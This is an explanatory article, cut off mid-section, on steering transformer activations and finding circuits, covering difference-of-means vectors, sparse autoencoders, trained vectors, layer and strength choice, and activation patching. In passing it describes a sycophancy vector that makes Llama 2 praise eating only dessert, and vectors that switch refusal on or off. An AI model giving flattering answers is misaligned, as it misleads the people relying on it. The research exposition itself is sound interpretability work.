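# Steering a transformer's internal computation directly instead of by prompting

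## What does it mean to intervene inside a transformer?

A large language model takes a piece of text and computes a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. Almost all current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass each fragment of text through a long stack of layers. The two familiar ways to change a model's behavior are to rewrite its prompt, which is the text it receives, and to train it further, which changes its weights, the numbers it keeps from one use to the next. Steering changes the numbers the model computes while it processes the prompt and produces an answer, without changing the prompt or the weights.

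Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, describe a model's possible behaviours as a landscape where training reshapes the ground, prompting changes the starting point, and steering deflects the path. But to judge any claim about steering, we need to know which numbers can be changed and what they might represent.

### One token's path through the model

Take the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a competent model continues with "Austin". The model cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, its embedding. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update at layer $i$ as

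$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}, \qquad r^{(0)} = e$$

where $e$ is the embedding, $a^{(i)}$ the output of the layer's attention block, $m^{(i)}$ the output of its MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"), and $r^{(i)}$ the stream after both. An activation is any such vector, computed for one token at one layer. In small models the stream has hundreds of dimensions and in large ones it can have tens of thousands, according to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They treat it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays available to every later layer unless one of them subtracts it again.

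Attention blocks move information between tokens. Each block contains several heads that work in parallel, and a head adds to the stream of token $j$ the sum

$$\sum_k A_{jk}\, W_O W_V\, x_k$$

Here $x_k$ is the current stream of token $k$. The weight $A_{jk}$ determines how much the head takes from that token, and the fixed matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information it takes and in what form it passes that information on. The model predicts the next token from the last token's stream, in this case that of "is", and only attention can carry information about Dallas to that position.

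The MLP block works on one token at a time and typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron uses a non-linear function to compute a number from the stream, then multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result back to the stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore calls a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". The network already adds directions to its own activations, and steering adds one more from outside.

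After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities that sum to one. The model outputs a token, which is added to the text, and the computation runs again. With only the embedding and unembedding and no layers between them, the model could learn only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

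### Where one can act

This anatomy offers four places to make a change.

| Place | What one changes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Input text | The tokens, and through them every activation that follows | As long as the text stays in the prompt |
| Residual stream | A token's running vector at a chosen layer | As long as one keeps applying the change |
| Single head or neuron | What one component adds to the stream | As long as one keeps applying the change |
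| Weights | The matrices that process every input | Until someone changes them back |

Steering covers the two middle rows. The first row is prompting, and on reasoning tasks steering is compared with two kinds of prompting. Direct prompting asks for only the answer. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out its steps first, either by showing it worked examples or with an instruction such as "think step by step". In the Dallas case, a directly prompted model has to get from Dallas to Texas to Austin inside its layers before it writes anything. A model with a chain-of-thought prompt can first write "Dallas is in Texas", then compute the capital from text that includes that sentence.

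### Why a concept might be a direction

Individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. Rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, produces a model that behaves identically. Anything meaningful in the stream should therefore be something that rotation preserves, and a direction is the simplest candidate.

There is older evidence for directions in word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" lands close to "queen". The linear representation hypothesis extends this to the activations of language models. In the version that *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) gives, an activation $h$ is approximately

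$$h = b + \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

with a constant vector $b$, nearly perpendicular unit directions $v_j$ that each stand for something a human could name, and coefficients $\alpha_j$ for how strongly each is present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example of "furriness": a text about cats should produce an activation that lies far along that direction. If the formula holds, one direction has two uses. Projecting $h$ onto $v_j$ measures the concept, and adding a multiple of $v_j$ to $h$ makes the concept more or less present for every layer that follows.

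*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that most of a network's arithmetic is linear, so directions are a natural way for it to represent concepts. A later layer can pick out a direction with a single multiplication. The paper also notes that only the step from concept to activation has to be linear. Whether a text is sarcastic may be a very complicated function of its words, but the network could still represent the result as one direction.

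*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. Ostermann and colleagues assume only that approximate linear structure is common and stable enough for interventions to work in practice, not that the hypothesis holds for every concept, layer or model. This weaker assumption is enough for steering, but explaining how the model works would require a stronger one.

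### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Unlike coordinates of the residual stream, neurons each pass separately through the non-linear function, so a rotation would change the model's behaviour. It therefore makes sense to ask what a single neuron means. Often, though, a neuron has no single clear meaning because it responds to unrelated things. Such neurons are called polysemantic. In a well-known case from an image model, one neuron responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars.

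The standard explanation is superposition, the idea that a network may represent more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are only almost perpendicular. To show that this can happen, Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained very small networks to compress a list of artificial features $x$ into fewer dimensions, $h = Wx$, and then recover them with $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. With five features and two dimensions, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three when all five were active most of the time. When the features were rarely active, it represented more of them at narrower angles. Features stored this way interfere, because each active feature looks like a faint trace of its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active together and ReLU can filter out the small errors.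 Without the ReLU, superposition disappeared. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways this can happen. In the simplest, the features are exactly perpendicular to each other but do not line up with individual neurons.

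### Sparse autoencoders

If features overlap in the neurons, one can try to unpack them with a second, much simpler network. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation $x$ and rewrites it as a short list of active features from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes

$$f = g\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}\big)$$

where $f$ holds one number per feature, $W_{enc}$ is a learned matrix with one row per feature, $b_{pre}$ and $b_{enc}$ are learned offsets, and $g$ is a non-linear function, traditionally ReLU. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation:

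$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\, f + b_{pre}$$

Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one feature in activation space, and this is the vector one would add in order to steer with that feature. In the classic design, training minimises

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k |f_k|$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises the total activity of the features, so that most of them stay at zero for any given input, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to sparsity relative to accuracy. Some variants replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. The dictionaries are large. For example, the SAEs that Arora and colleagues tested on Llama 3.1 8B have eight times as many features as the activation has dimensions.

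This loss doesn't measure meaning. An SAE finds a list of directions that can approximately rebuild activations using only a few at a time, but calling these directions the model's own concepts is a further claim. Arora and colleagues list the known defects of SAEs: the reconstruction leaves an error that nobody can interpret, one concept may split across several narrow features, and a specific feature may absorb cases that belong to a general one.

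In the autumn of 2026, several researchers asked whether the extra network is necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic examples of superposition. In this account, a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect related ones. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B found that roughly 90 percent of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis and says that the figure depends on the chosen thresholds.

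In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the expert blocks of a Qwen model (MLP blocks, only a few of which process each token), and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. They still found some neurons that are genuinely polysemantic. Part of the disagreement may come from looking at what makes a neuron fire instead of what it adds. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron that adds the token "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and the other about the Gospel writer John. In their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of cases or fewer.

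In a reply published soon after, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) argues that the share of neurons is the wrong measure. Across 23 open models, with the same 2.9 percent allowance, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token, but the number of neurons still rose. In the Gemma 3 family, it rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. That is a lot of neurons to read for one token, even if each is clearly labelled.

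This dispute matters less for steering than one might expect, because a neuron writes along a fixed direction and an SAE feature also has a direction, so either can serve as a target. Shone and Dunlap report that the output vectors of well-chosen neurons steer about as well as trained methods do. It is still unclear which set of directions to search, and whether one has to train a dictionary first.

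### Reading a concept and changing it

Suppose someone wants to show that the model in the Dallas example really passes through "Texas". One method is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes an activation and predicts whether the concept is present. A linear probe has the form

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot h + c$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability, $h$ the activation, and $w$ and $c$ the numbers the probe learns. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives the example of a probe for whether the output will be in French, in which $w$ serves as the English–French direction. A successful probe shows that the information is there. It cannot show that the model uses it, since "Texas" might sit in the activation as a by-product while the model gets to "Austin" by another route.

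Causal evidence requires changing part of the model's computation and running the model again. One can remove a component's contribution (ablation), or copy an activation from a run on a prompt about another city into the run on Dallas (activation patching). If the answer changes to the capital of the other city's state, the copied activation affected the answer. Arora and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They found small sets of neurons that encode single steps, such as the one from a city to its state, and steering those neurons changed the model's output.

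Intervening provides stronger evidence than probing, but it can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a brain scan of a dead salmon in which standard statistics seemed to find regions that responded to human emotions. The paper collects similar cases from AI research, where probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. Ostermann and colleagues, who favour steering, also warn that modifying a behaviour does not imply that one has captured the reasoning behind it. For example, a vector that makes a model more honest in tests may act through honesty or through something that correlated with honesty in the examples used to derive the vector.

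### Three strands of research

Activation steering is the most practical of the three strands. Researchers choose a behaviour and compute a direction for it, usually by comparing activations with and without the behaviour. They then add that direction to the activations at certain layers while the model generates text. The method succeeds if the behaviour changes and the rest of the text stays usable.

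Representation engineering overlaps heavily with steering, but it focuses on the representation itself, both measuring and manipulating it. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) defines a concept as a unit vector that can be used both to probe a model and to control it.

Circuit analysis is the study of which parts of a model compute a behaviour and how they connect. Arora and colleagues define a circuit as a sparse subgraph of the model's computation. Its nodes are units such as neurons or SAE features at particular tokens, and its edges represent causal influence between them. Researchers find circuits mostly by changing or removing parts of the model and measuring the effect on the output. They can then alter the parts they find.

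Researchers still dispute whether intervening inside a model improves its reasoning. Adding a vector might raise accuracy because the model can now compute something it could not compute before, or because it starts to write out its steps, which a chain-of-thought prompt would also make it do. Researchers also dispute whether they can reliably identify what they are intervening on. If several directions or circuits fit the same evidence, we cannot tell from a successful intervention which one the model uses. Méloux and colleagues consider this problem, known as identifiability, critical to understanding why the field is so prone to false discoveries.

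## How is a steering vector made and applied?

Steering usually comes down to adding a multiple of a vector $v$ to the model's activations $h$ while it answers a new prompt:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive steering strength $\alpha$ should make the behaviour more likely, and a negative one less likely. Adding the vector increases computation by only about 0.0002 percent for a model with 7 billion parameters, according to *On representation steering* (Wu, 2025). Steering methods differ mainly in how they obtain $v$.

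### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream has only three dimensions. The mean activation is $(2,1,0)$ over texts that show some behaviour and $(0,1,0)$ over texts that don't. The difference of means is

$$v = (2,1,0) - (0,1,0) = (2,0,0)$$

The second coordinate is 1 in both averages, perhaps because all the texts are in English, and the subtraction cancels it.

Now the model reads a new prompt and the last token has the activation $h = (0.5,-1,2)$. Let the vocabulary contain only two tokens: A, whose logit is the first coordinate, and B, whose logit is the third. Softmax gives

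$$P(A) = \frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5}+e^{2}} \approx 0.18$$

With $\alpha = 1.5$ the activation becomes $(0.5,-1,2) + 1.5\,(2,0,0) = (3.5,-1,2)$, and

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{3.5}}{e^{3.5}+e^{2}} \approx 0.82$$

Doubling the strength to 3 raises the probability only to 0.99, while $\alpha = -1$ lowers it to 0.03. In a real model, the added vector passes through many non-linear layers before it affects the logits, so the effect of a given strength is much harder to predict.

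### Differences of means

The simplest method needs only two prompts. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) called it Activation Addition, or ActAdd, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. To make a model's text more loving, they ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", padding the shorter prompt so that both had the same number of tokens. They subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at a chosen layer, multiplied the difference by a strength, typically below 15, and added the result to the activations of the user's prompt at the same layer. After "I hate you because", the steered model continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

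Two words differ in more than sentiment, though, and a single pair cannot separate the intended difference from the accidental ones. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, noted that ActAdd did not work consistently across behaviours and prompts. Their own method, CAA, averages over hundreds of pairs:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_p,\,c_n)\in D} \big[a_L(p,c_p) - a_L(p,c_n)\big]$$

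Each prompt $p$ is a multiple-choice question, $c_p$ is the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, $c_n$ is the other letter, and $a_L$ is the activation at layer $L$ on the answer letter. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. The two versions of a pair differ only in the answer letter, so subtracting their activations cancels the content of the question. If A were always the answer that shows the behaviour, the vector would also include the difference between the letters, which is a reason to vary which letter is used.

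Panickssery and colleagues added the vector to every token after the user's prompt. They prompted Llama 2 7B for an opinion on eating only dessert at every meal. With the sycophancy vector at strength 2, the model generated a reply calling this a great idea, and at strength −2 it generated one advising against it. Making a vector only requires running the model forwards and takes less than five minutes on one GPU.

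Some behaviours, such as writing about the sea, have no natural opposite to subtract. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) instead subtracts the average activation over a sample of general training text. Without the second average, the vector in the worked example would be $(2,1,0)$, and steering would also change the coordinate that has nothing to do with the behaviour.

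### Principal components of paired differences

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, did not label their examples. They put each text into a template that asks how much of a concept, such as honesty, it contains, and recorded the activation at the last token, just before the model would answer. They then paired the texts, subtracted one activation from the other within each pair, and took the first principal component of the differences. This is the unit vector $v$ that maximises

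$$\sum_i (v\cdot d_i)^2$$

where $d_i$ is the difference for pair $i$, after centring. Between 5 and 128 examples usually sufficed. A principal component has no sign, since $v$ and $-v$ fit equally well, so one still needs a few labelled examples to tell which end means more honesty.

The method finds whatever varies most, which may not be the intended concept. Suppose the pairs in the worked example also differ at random by 3 in the second coordinate, so half the differences are $(2,3,0)$ and half are $(2,-3,0)$. Their average is still $(2,0,0)$, but the first principal component points along the second coordinate. This fits Zou and colleagues' observation that pairing can work better when the two texts are alike in everything but the target.

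They also used two operations besides addition. The first strengthens whichever side of the direction the activation is already on:

$$h' = h + \mathrm{sign}(h\cdot v)\,v$$

The other removes the direction altogether:

$$h' = h - \frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$$

In the worked example, removing the direction sets the first coordinate to zero and lowers $P(A)$ to 0.12. Unlike subtracting a fixed multiple of $v$, removal doesn't change an activation that has no component along $v$.

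### Probe weights and selected attention heads

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, steered individual attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. They wanted LLaMA-7B to repeat fewer common misconceptions and used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions with true and false answers. For each head, they trained a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones using the head's activation at the last token. Many heads did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3 percent on held-out examples. They kept the $K$ best heads and shifted only those:

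$$z_h' = z_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$$

Here $z_h$ is the head's activation before it writes to the stream, $\theta_h$ is the "truthful" direction for that head, and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of activations along that direction. A search over settings gave 48 heads and $\alpha = 15$.

The difference of means worked better for $\theta_h$ than the more obvious choice, the probe's own weight vector. Li and colleagues scored LLaMA-7B by multiplying a score for truth by a score for informativeness. Without steering, the model scored 30.5 percent. The probe weights raised this to 34.8 percent and the difference of means to 42.3 percent, each at its own best strength. A random direction reached 31.2 percent.

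A likely reason is that a probe only has to separate two groups. It can put a lot of weight on a coordinate where the groups differ slightly but very consistently, and pushing an activation along that coordinate does not bring it to where the true answers are. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap over 500 concepts in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark of steering methods. Probes detected concepts about as well as differences of means did, but their steering scores were less than half as high.

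Li and colleagues add the same constant vector for every token the model generates, so they could also write it permanently into the bias terms of the attention layers. In this special case, steering is equivalent to a small edit to the weights.

### Vectors trained by gradient descent

One can also treat $v$ as something to train. The model's weights stay frozen, and gradient descent adjusts $v$ until responses that show the behaviour become more likely:

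$$\max_v \sum_t \log P\big(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x;\; h \leftarrow h+v\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ the $t$-th token of an example response. In this plain form the method did badly in *AXBENCH*, where it came last of all the steering methods. Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, came first among them. It trains a single vector $w$ to detect a concept and to produce it. During training, the intervention is

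$$h_i' = h_i + \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in \mathrm{TopK}} \mathrm{ReLU}(h_j\cdot w)\Big)\, w$$

The term in brackets is the average of the $k$ highest readings along $w$, which measures how strongly the text already expresses the concept. Training minimises the language-modelling loss plus a penalty on all the other readings, which discourages $w$ from responding to unrelated tokens. Once trained, $w$ works like any other steering vector.

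Other methods train the vector on preferences between two responses to the same prompt, one with the concept and one without. RePS, from *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), trains the vector for two objectives. For the first, it adds the vector at a random positive strength and trains it to make the response with the concept more likely than the one without. For the second, it removes the vector's direction from the activations, using the projection described above, and trains for the reverse preference. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes the second objective as modeling concept suppression.

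An earlier method, BiPO, randomly flips the vector's sign instead of removing the vector, and limits how far the steered model can move from the original. RePS drops that limit because the original model usually assigns low probability to the steered responses, so staying close to it would hinder steering. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a case study of refusal, used only the half of RePS that adds the vector. Its loss gives more weight to the desired response when the original model assigns that response a low probability.

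### Steering along an SAE feature

A sparse autoencoder provides ready-made steering directions, since each feature $k$ has its own column $d_k$ in the decoder matrix $W_{dec}$. The simplest way to steer is to add $\alpha d_k$ to the model's activations. Wu and colleagues set $\alpha$ as a multiple of the feature's highest recorded activation, so the steering strength scales with the feature's natural range.

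The alternative is clamping, which fixes the feature at a chosen value $c$ whatever the input. But if one sent the altered feature list through the decoder and handed the result to the model, the model would also lose everything the autoencoder had failed to rebuild. One therefore subtracts the autoencoder's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ from the unaltered activation $x$ to get the error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, and adds it back:

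$$h' = W_{dec}f' + b_{pre} + e = x + (c - f_k)\,d_k$$

where $f'$ is the list of feature values $f$ with feature $k$ set to $c$. The error and the other features drop out. What remains is an ordinary steering vector with a strength that depends on the input, so a token where the feature is already at $c$ gets no push.

Suppose a feature has direction $(1,0,0)$ and value 0.5, and the autoencoder rebuilds the earlier activation $(0.5,-1,2)$ as $(0.5,-0.8,1.9)$. Clamping the feature to 3.5 with the correction gives $(3.5,-1,2)$, the same as before. Without the correction, it gives $(3.5,-0.8,1.9)$. The reconstruction error changes the other two coordinates, and would do so even if the feature stayed at 0.5.

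Choosing a feature is also hard. Wu and colleagues normally chose features by their labels, but they also tried picking the feature that best detected the concept in labelled examples. This improved detection a lot but made steering slightly worse. Detection uses an SAE feature's encoder, while steering uses its decoder, so a feature that detects a concept well won't necessarily steer the model towards it well.

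### Which activations should the vector come from?

All of these methods start from recorded activations or example responses, and until recently few papers closely examined the choice of source. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (July 2026) varied the source and kept the rest of the procedure fixed. They steered Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards 20 targets: 11 things to mention (such as cats or coffee), 7 personas or styles, refusal, and readable nonsense. They built vectors with up to five standard methods, added them only while the model generated its answer, and searched the same range of layers and strengths each time. Another language model judged the answers, and an answer counted as a success only if it showed the target and remained readable.

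The source text could be a prompt that asks for the behaviour, an answer that shows it, or both. The researchers either took the activation at the last token or averaged the activations over all tokens.

| Source text | Activation used | Llama | Qwen | Gemma | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Last token | 0.336 | 0.506 | 0.586 | 0.476 |
| Prompt only | Mean of all tokens | 0.164 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.333 |
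| Prompt and answer | Last token | 0.060 | 0.210 | 0.473 | 0.248 |
| Prompt and answer | Mean of all tokens | 0.231 | 0.527 | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | Last token | 0.078 | 0.241 | 0.330 | 0.216 |
| Answer only | Mean of all tokens | 0.119 | 0.193 | 0.281 | 0.198 |

The answers alone are the worst source for a steering vector, even though they are full of the target behaviour. The best source on average is the moment before the model begins to answer, which contains no example of the behaviour. Ye and colleagues conclude that a good steering vector captures what the model is about to do rather than what it has already written.

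One test used 16 tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word, in which the work of finding an answer is easy to separate from the answer itself. The model has to find an opposite just before it answers "big" with "small", and that work is over once it has written "small". Activations from before the answer steered all three models far better than activations that included it.

Style is less clear-cut, because a model halfway through an answer full of emojis is still about to write more of them. That would explain why vectors averaged over the prompt and answer work fairly well. When Ye and colleagues removed the component of those vectors that also appears just before an answer, success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points.

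The state before an answer also contains a lot that has nothing to do with the target. One of their prompts for dogs gives an instruction and several examples, then asks what helps with stress during the week, and breaks off at "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". The activation at "my" reflects the preparation to write "dog", but also the question, the chat format and the half-finished sentence. Tail subtraction removes this shared part. One runs the final question and the unfinished answer again without the instruction and examples, and subtracts:

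$$\tilde{s}_i = h(\text{full prompt}_i) - h(\text{tail only}_i)$$

The average of these differences is the steering vector. On Gemma, success was 0.29 with a plain average over the full prompts, 0.60 after subtracting ordinary negative examples, and 0.86 with tail subtraction. The same three figures were 0.41, 0.58 and 0.73 for Qwen, and 0.17, 0.35 and 0.55 for Llama. Tail subtraction is still a difference of means, but it uses a much closer comparison text. It helped less with principal components, which already did better than averages before tail subtraction.

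These are the best scores over a grid of layers and strengths, so anyone who has to fix the settings in advance should expect lower scores. Prompt-only sources still beat averaged answers when Ye and colleagues chose the settings on separate questions. They tested no model above 9 billion parameters, and they note that an earlier study of persona vectors reached a different conclusion about source texts. CAA also doesn't quite fit the pattern, since it takes activations from an answer letter and still works, perhaps because the letter commits the model to an answer whose content it hasn't yet written out.

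### Layer and strength

The model may not have computed the concept yet at an early layer, and few layers remain to act on the change at a late one. Panickssery and colleagues saw part of this in Llama 2 7B Chat, which has 32 layers. Activations for refusing and complying answers became separable quite suddenly at layer 10, and steering worked best around layer 13.

The best layer depends on what one wants to change. Turner and colleagues' vector for weddings worked even at the first layer of GPT-2-XL, was most effective at layer 6 of 48, and became less effective at later layers. At layer 6, more than 90 percent of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2 percent without steering. It probably takes less computation to represent the topic of weddings than to decide whether to refuse a request.

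In practice, researchers choose settings such as the layer by testing several options. For a vector that makes a model seek a relationship with its user, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) tried nine layers of Llama 3.1 70B and three lengths of training. It chose layer 31, weighting the steering effect and the coherence of the text equally.

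Strengths from different papers are not comparable, because $\alpha$ can multiply different quantities. CAA multiplies the raw difference of means, Li and colleagues measure strength in standard deviations, and Wu and colleagues scale most vectors to length 1 and then multiply by an activation measured on data. If $v$ in the worked example were scaled to $(1,0,0)$, the same intervention would have a strength of 3 instead of 1.5.

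### One token or every token

Most methods keep adding the vector for as long as the model generates text. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, October 2026) tests whether this is necessary, using prefix steering that starts at the last token of the prompt and stops after one or five tokens. Zhu and Zhu tested it on two Qwen3 and two OLMo 3 models, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, with tasks covering safety, sentiment, politeness, and two ways of formatting the final answer to a mathematics problem.

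Steering briefly often kept much of the control that steering every token gave, and it did less damage to the model's general ability. In one example, steering only the last token of a request for instructions to make a drug led the model to begin with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse without further steering. The formatting tasks suggest that the effect can last beyond the opening of a response. In those tasks, the model first reasoned through the problem, and the brief steering at the start still affected how it wrote the answer at the end.

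A brief change can keep affecting the output because later tokens attend to the altered token, and because the words the model writes as a result become part of the text it continues from. Zhu and Zhu's experiments do not show which of these matters more.

They did work out how much stronger a single push has to be. Suppose one adds $\lambda v$ at a set of positions $S$, and an attention head gives position $i$ the weight $a_i$. To have about the same effect on that head's output by changing only position $j$, one needs the strength

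$$\beta^* = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i\in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

If attention is spread equally over 128 tokens, each steered at a strength of 0.1, a single steered token would need a strength of 12.8 to match them. The match is exact only if steering leaves the attention weights unchanged, which it normally doesn't. Still, on OLMo 3 7B the predicted strength gave the smallest average mismatch of the strengths tested. It may not be the best strength to use, because imitating full steering perfectly could also bring back its side effects.

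Steering every token achieved stronger control in some settings, as did schedules that gradually weaken the steering or adapt it to the activation, but none of these methods was consistently better on both control and ability. Steering every token may still be the better choice for a user who cares mostly about control. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* trains vectors specifically for interventions on the prompt and learns the steering strength together with the vector.

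### Why too much strength breaks the text

Every group that raised the steering strength far enough got worse results. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 and human readers both judged the text to be worse at larger multipliers, and they restricted the range. In *AXBENCH*, higher strength lowered the instruction-following score for every steering method. The concept score also eventually fell when Wu and colleagues steered at the earlier of the two layers they tested in each model. Li and colleagues' combined score rose and then fell. At high strength, their model increasingly answered "I have no comment", which is never false but gives no information.

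These papers mostly report the damage without tracing its cause, but the arithmetic suggests several. One is that transformer layers usually rescale the residual stream to a standard size before processing it, so a very large addition shrinks everything else. In the worked example, the third coordinate carries the evidence for token B. If we rescale each activation to length 1, this coordinate is 0.87 before steering, 0.48 at $\alpha = 1.5$, and 0.10 at $\alpha = 10$, where it would have little effect on later layers. In a real model, the same shrinking would affect information about the subject of the sentence, its grammar and the user's question.

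Another cause is leakage into other features. Ostermann and colleagues list this among the open problems of steering, because directions that are not perpendicular interfere with each other. Suppose an unrelated feature is computed by taking the dot product of the activation with $u = (0.28, 0.96, 0)$ and passing the result through a ReLU. Without steering, the dot product is −0.82, so the feature is off. At $\alpha = 1.5$ it is 0.02, hardly noticeable, but at $\alpha = 3$ it is 0.86. Doubling the strength has raised $P(A)$ only from 0.82 to 0.99, and it has switched on the unrelated feature. A real model has thousands of such features, and if one steers every token, the side effects enter the text and the model continues from there.

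A cleaner vector helps limit the damage, which is one attraction of tail subtraction. Changing fewer components also helps. When Li and colleagues shifted all heads instead of the best 48, their highest combined score fell from 42.3 percent to 35.4 percent. They also tried steering individual coordinates chosen from across the model, which produced more true answers than steering whole heads. But this raised the model's prediction loss on ordinary web text from 2.16 to 4.01, while steering whole heads raised it only to 2.41.

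COAST, one of the two steering methods in Zhu and Zhu's experiments, turns the activation towards the steering direction until it reaches a chosen angle, and keeps its length the same. This rules out the enormous activations that plain addition can produce, but it still weakens the activation's other content. Turning the activation in the worked example to within 30 degrees of $v$ gives roughly $(1.98, -0.51, 1.02)$. $P(A)$ rises to 0.72, but the other two coordinates shrink to about half their previous size. Steering fewer tokens avoids some of this loss, because it doesn't directly change the activations of the remaining tokens.

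## How is a circuit found, and how can it be altered?

Circuit analysis starts with a behaviour and looks for the parts of the model that produce it, which one doesn't need to know to build a steering vector. Much of the method comes from work on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, and on one kind of sentence. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, called this task indirect object identification (IOI). They measured performance by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 and preferred the right name 99.3 percent of the time.

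### Removing a component

To test whether a head matters, researchers can ablate it and measure how far the logit difference falls. The result depends on what replaces the head's output. Suppose a head's output along some direction is 12 when a name has occurred twice and 8 when it hasn't.

Zero ablation sets the output to 0, a value the head never produces. Later layers may depend on a value near 10, so the model can fail for reasons unrelated to names. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy.

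Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a set of reference texts. If the output is 12 when a text repeats a name and 8 when it doesn't, and half the texts repeat one, the average is 10. This keeps what is constant in the head's output and removes what varies. If all the reference texts repeated a name, the average would be 12 and the ablation would remove nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three different names.

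Resampling ablation replaces the head's output with its output on one other input, here 8 for a sentence without a repeated name. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, cites the main argument for resampling, which is that the component only takes values it would really take.

### Activation patching

Resampling is more informative if one chooses the other input carefully. For activation patching, as in the earlier Dallas example, one takes the activation from a changed prompt that differs from the original, or clean, prompt in some relevant way. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the effect of component $e$ as

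$$S(e) = Y\big(x, M_e(x')\big) - Y\big(x, M_e(x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the clean prompt, $x'$ the changed one, $M_e$ the component's activation, and $Y$ the output score. If the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and 1 after patching a head, that head's effect is −2.

One can also start from the changed prompt and restore a component's clean activation. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) explains that patching the clean run tests whether the component is necessary, while restoring its activation in the changed run tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can give different results. For example, if either of two heads can do a job alone, removing one changes nothing, but restoring one brings the answer back.

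The changed prompt also determines which behaviour one is studying. Mueller and colleagues note that if it replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name rather than identifying the indirect object.

A head can affect the output directly, by adding to the residual stream, or indirectly, by changing what later heads do. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these routes. It changes only what chosen receivers get from the head.

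### The indirect object circuit

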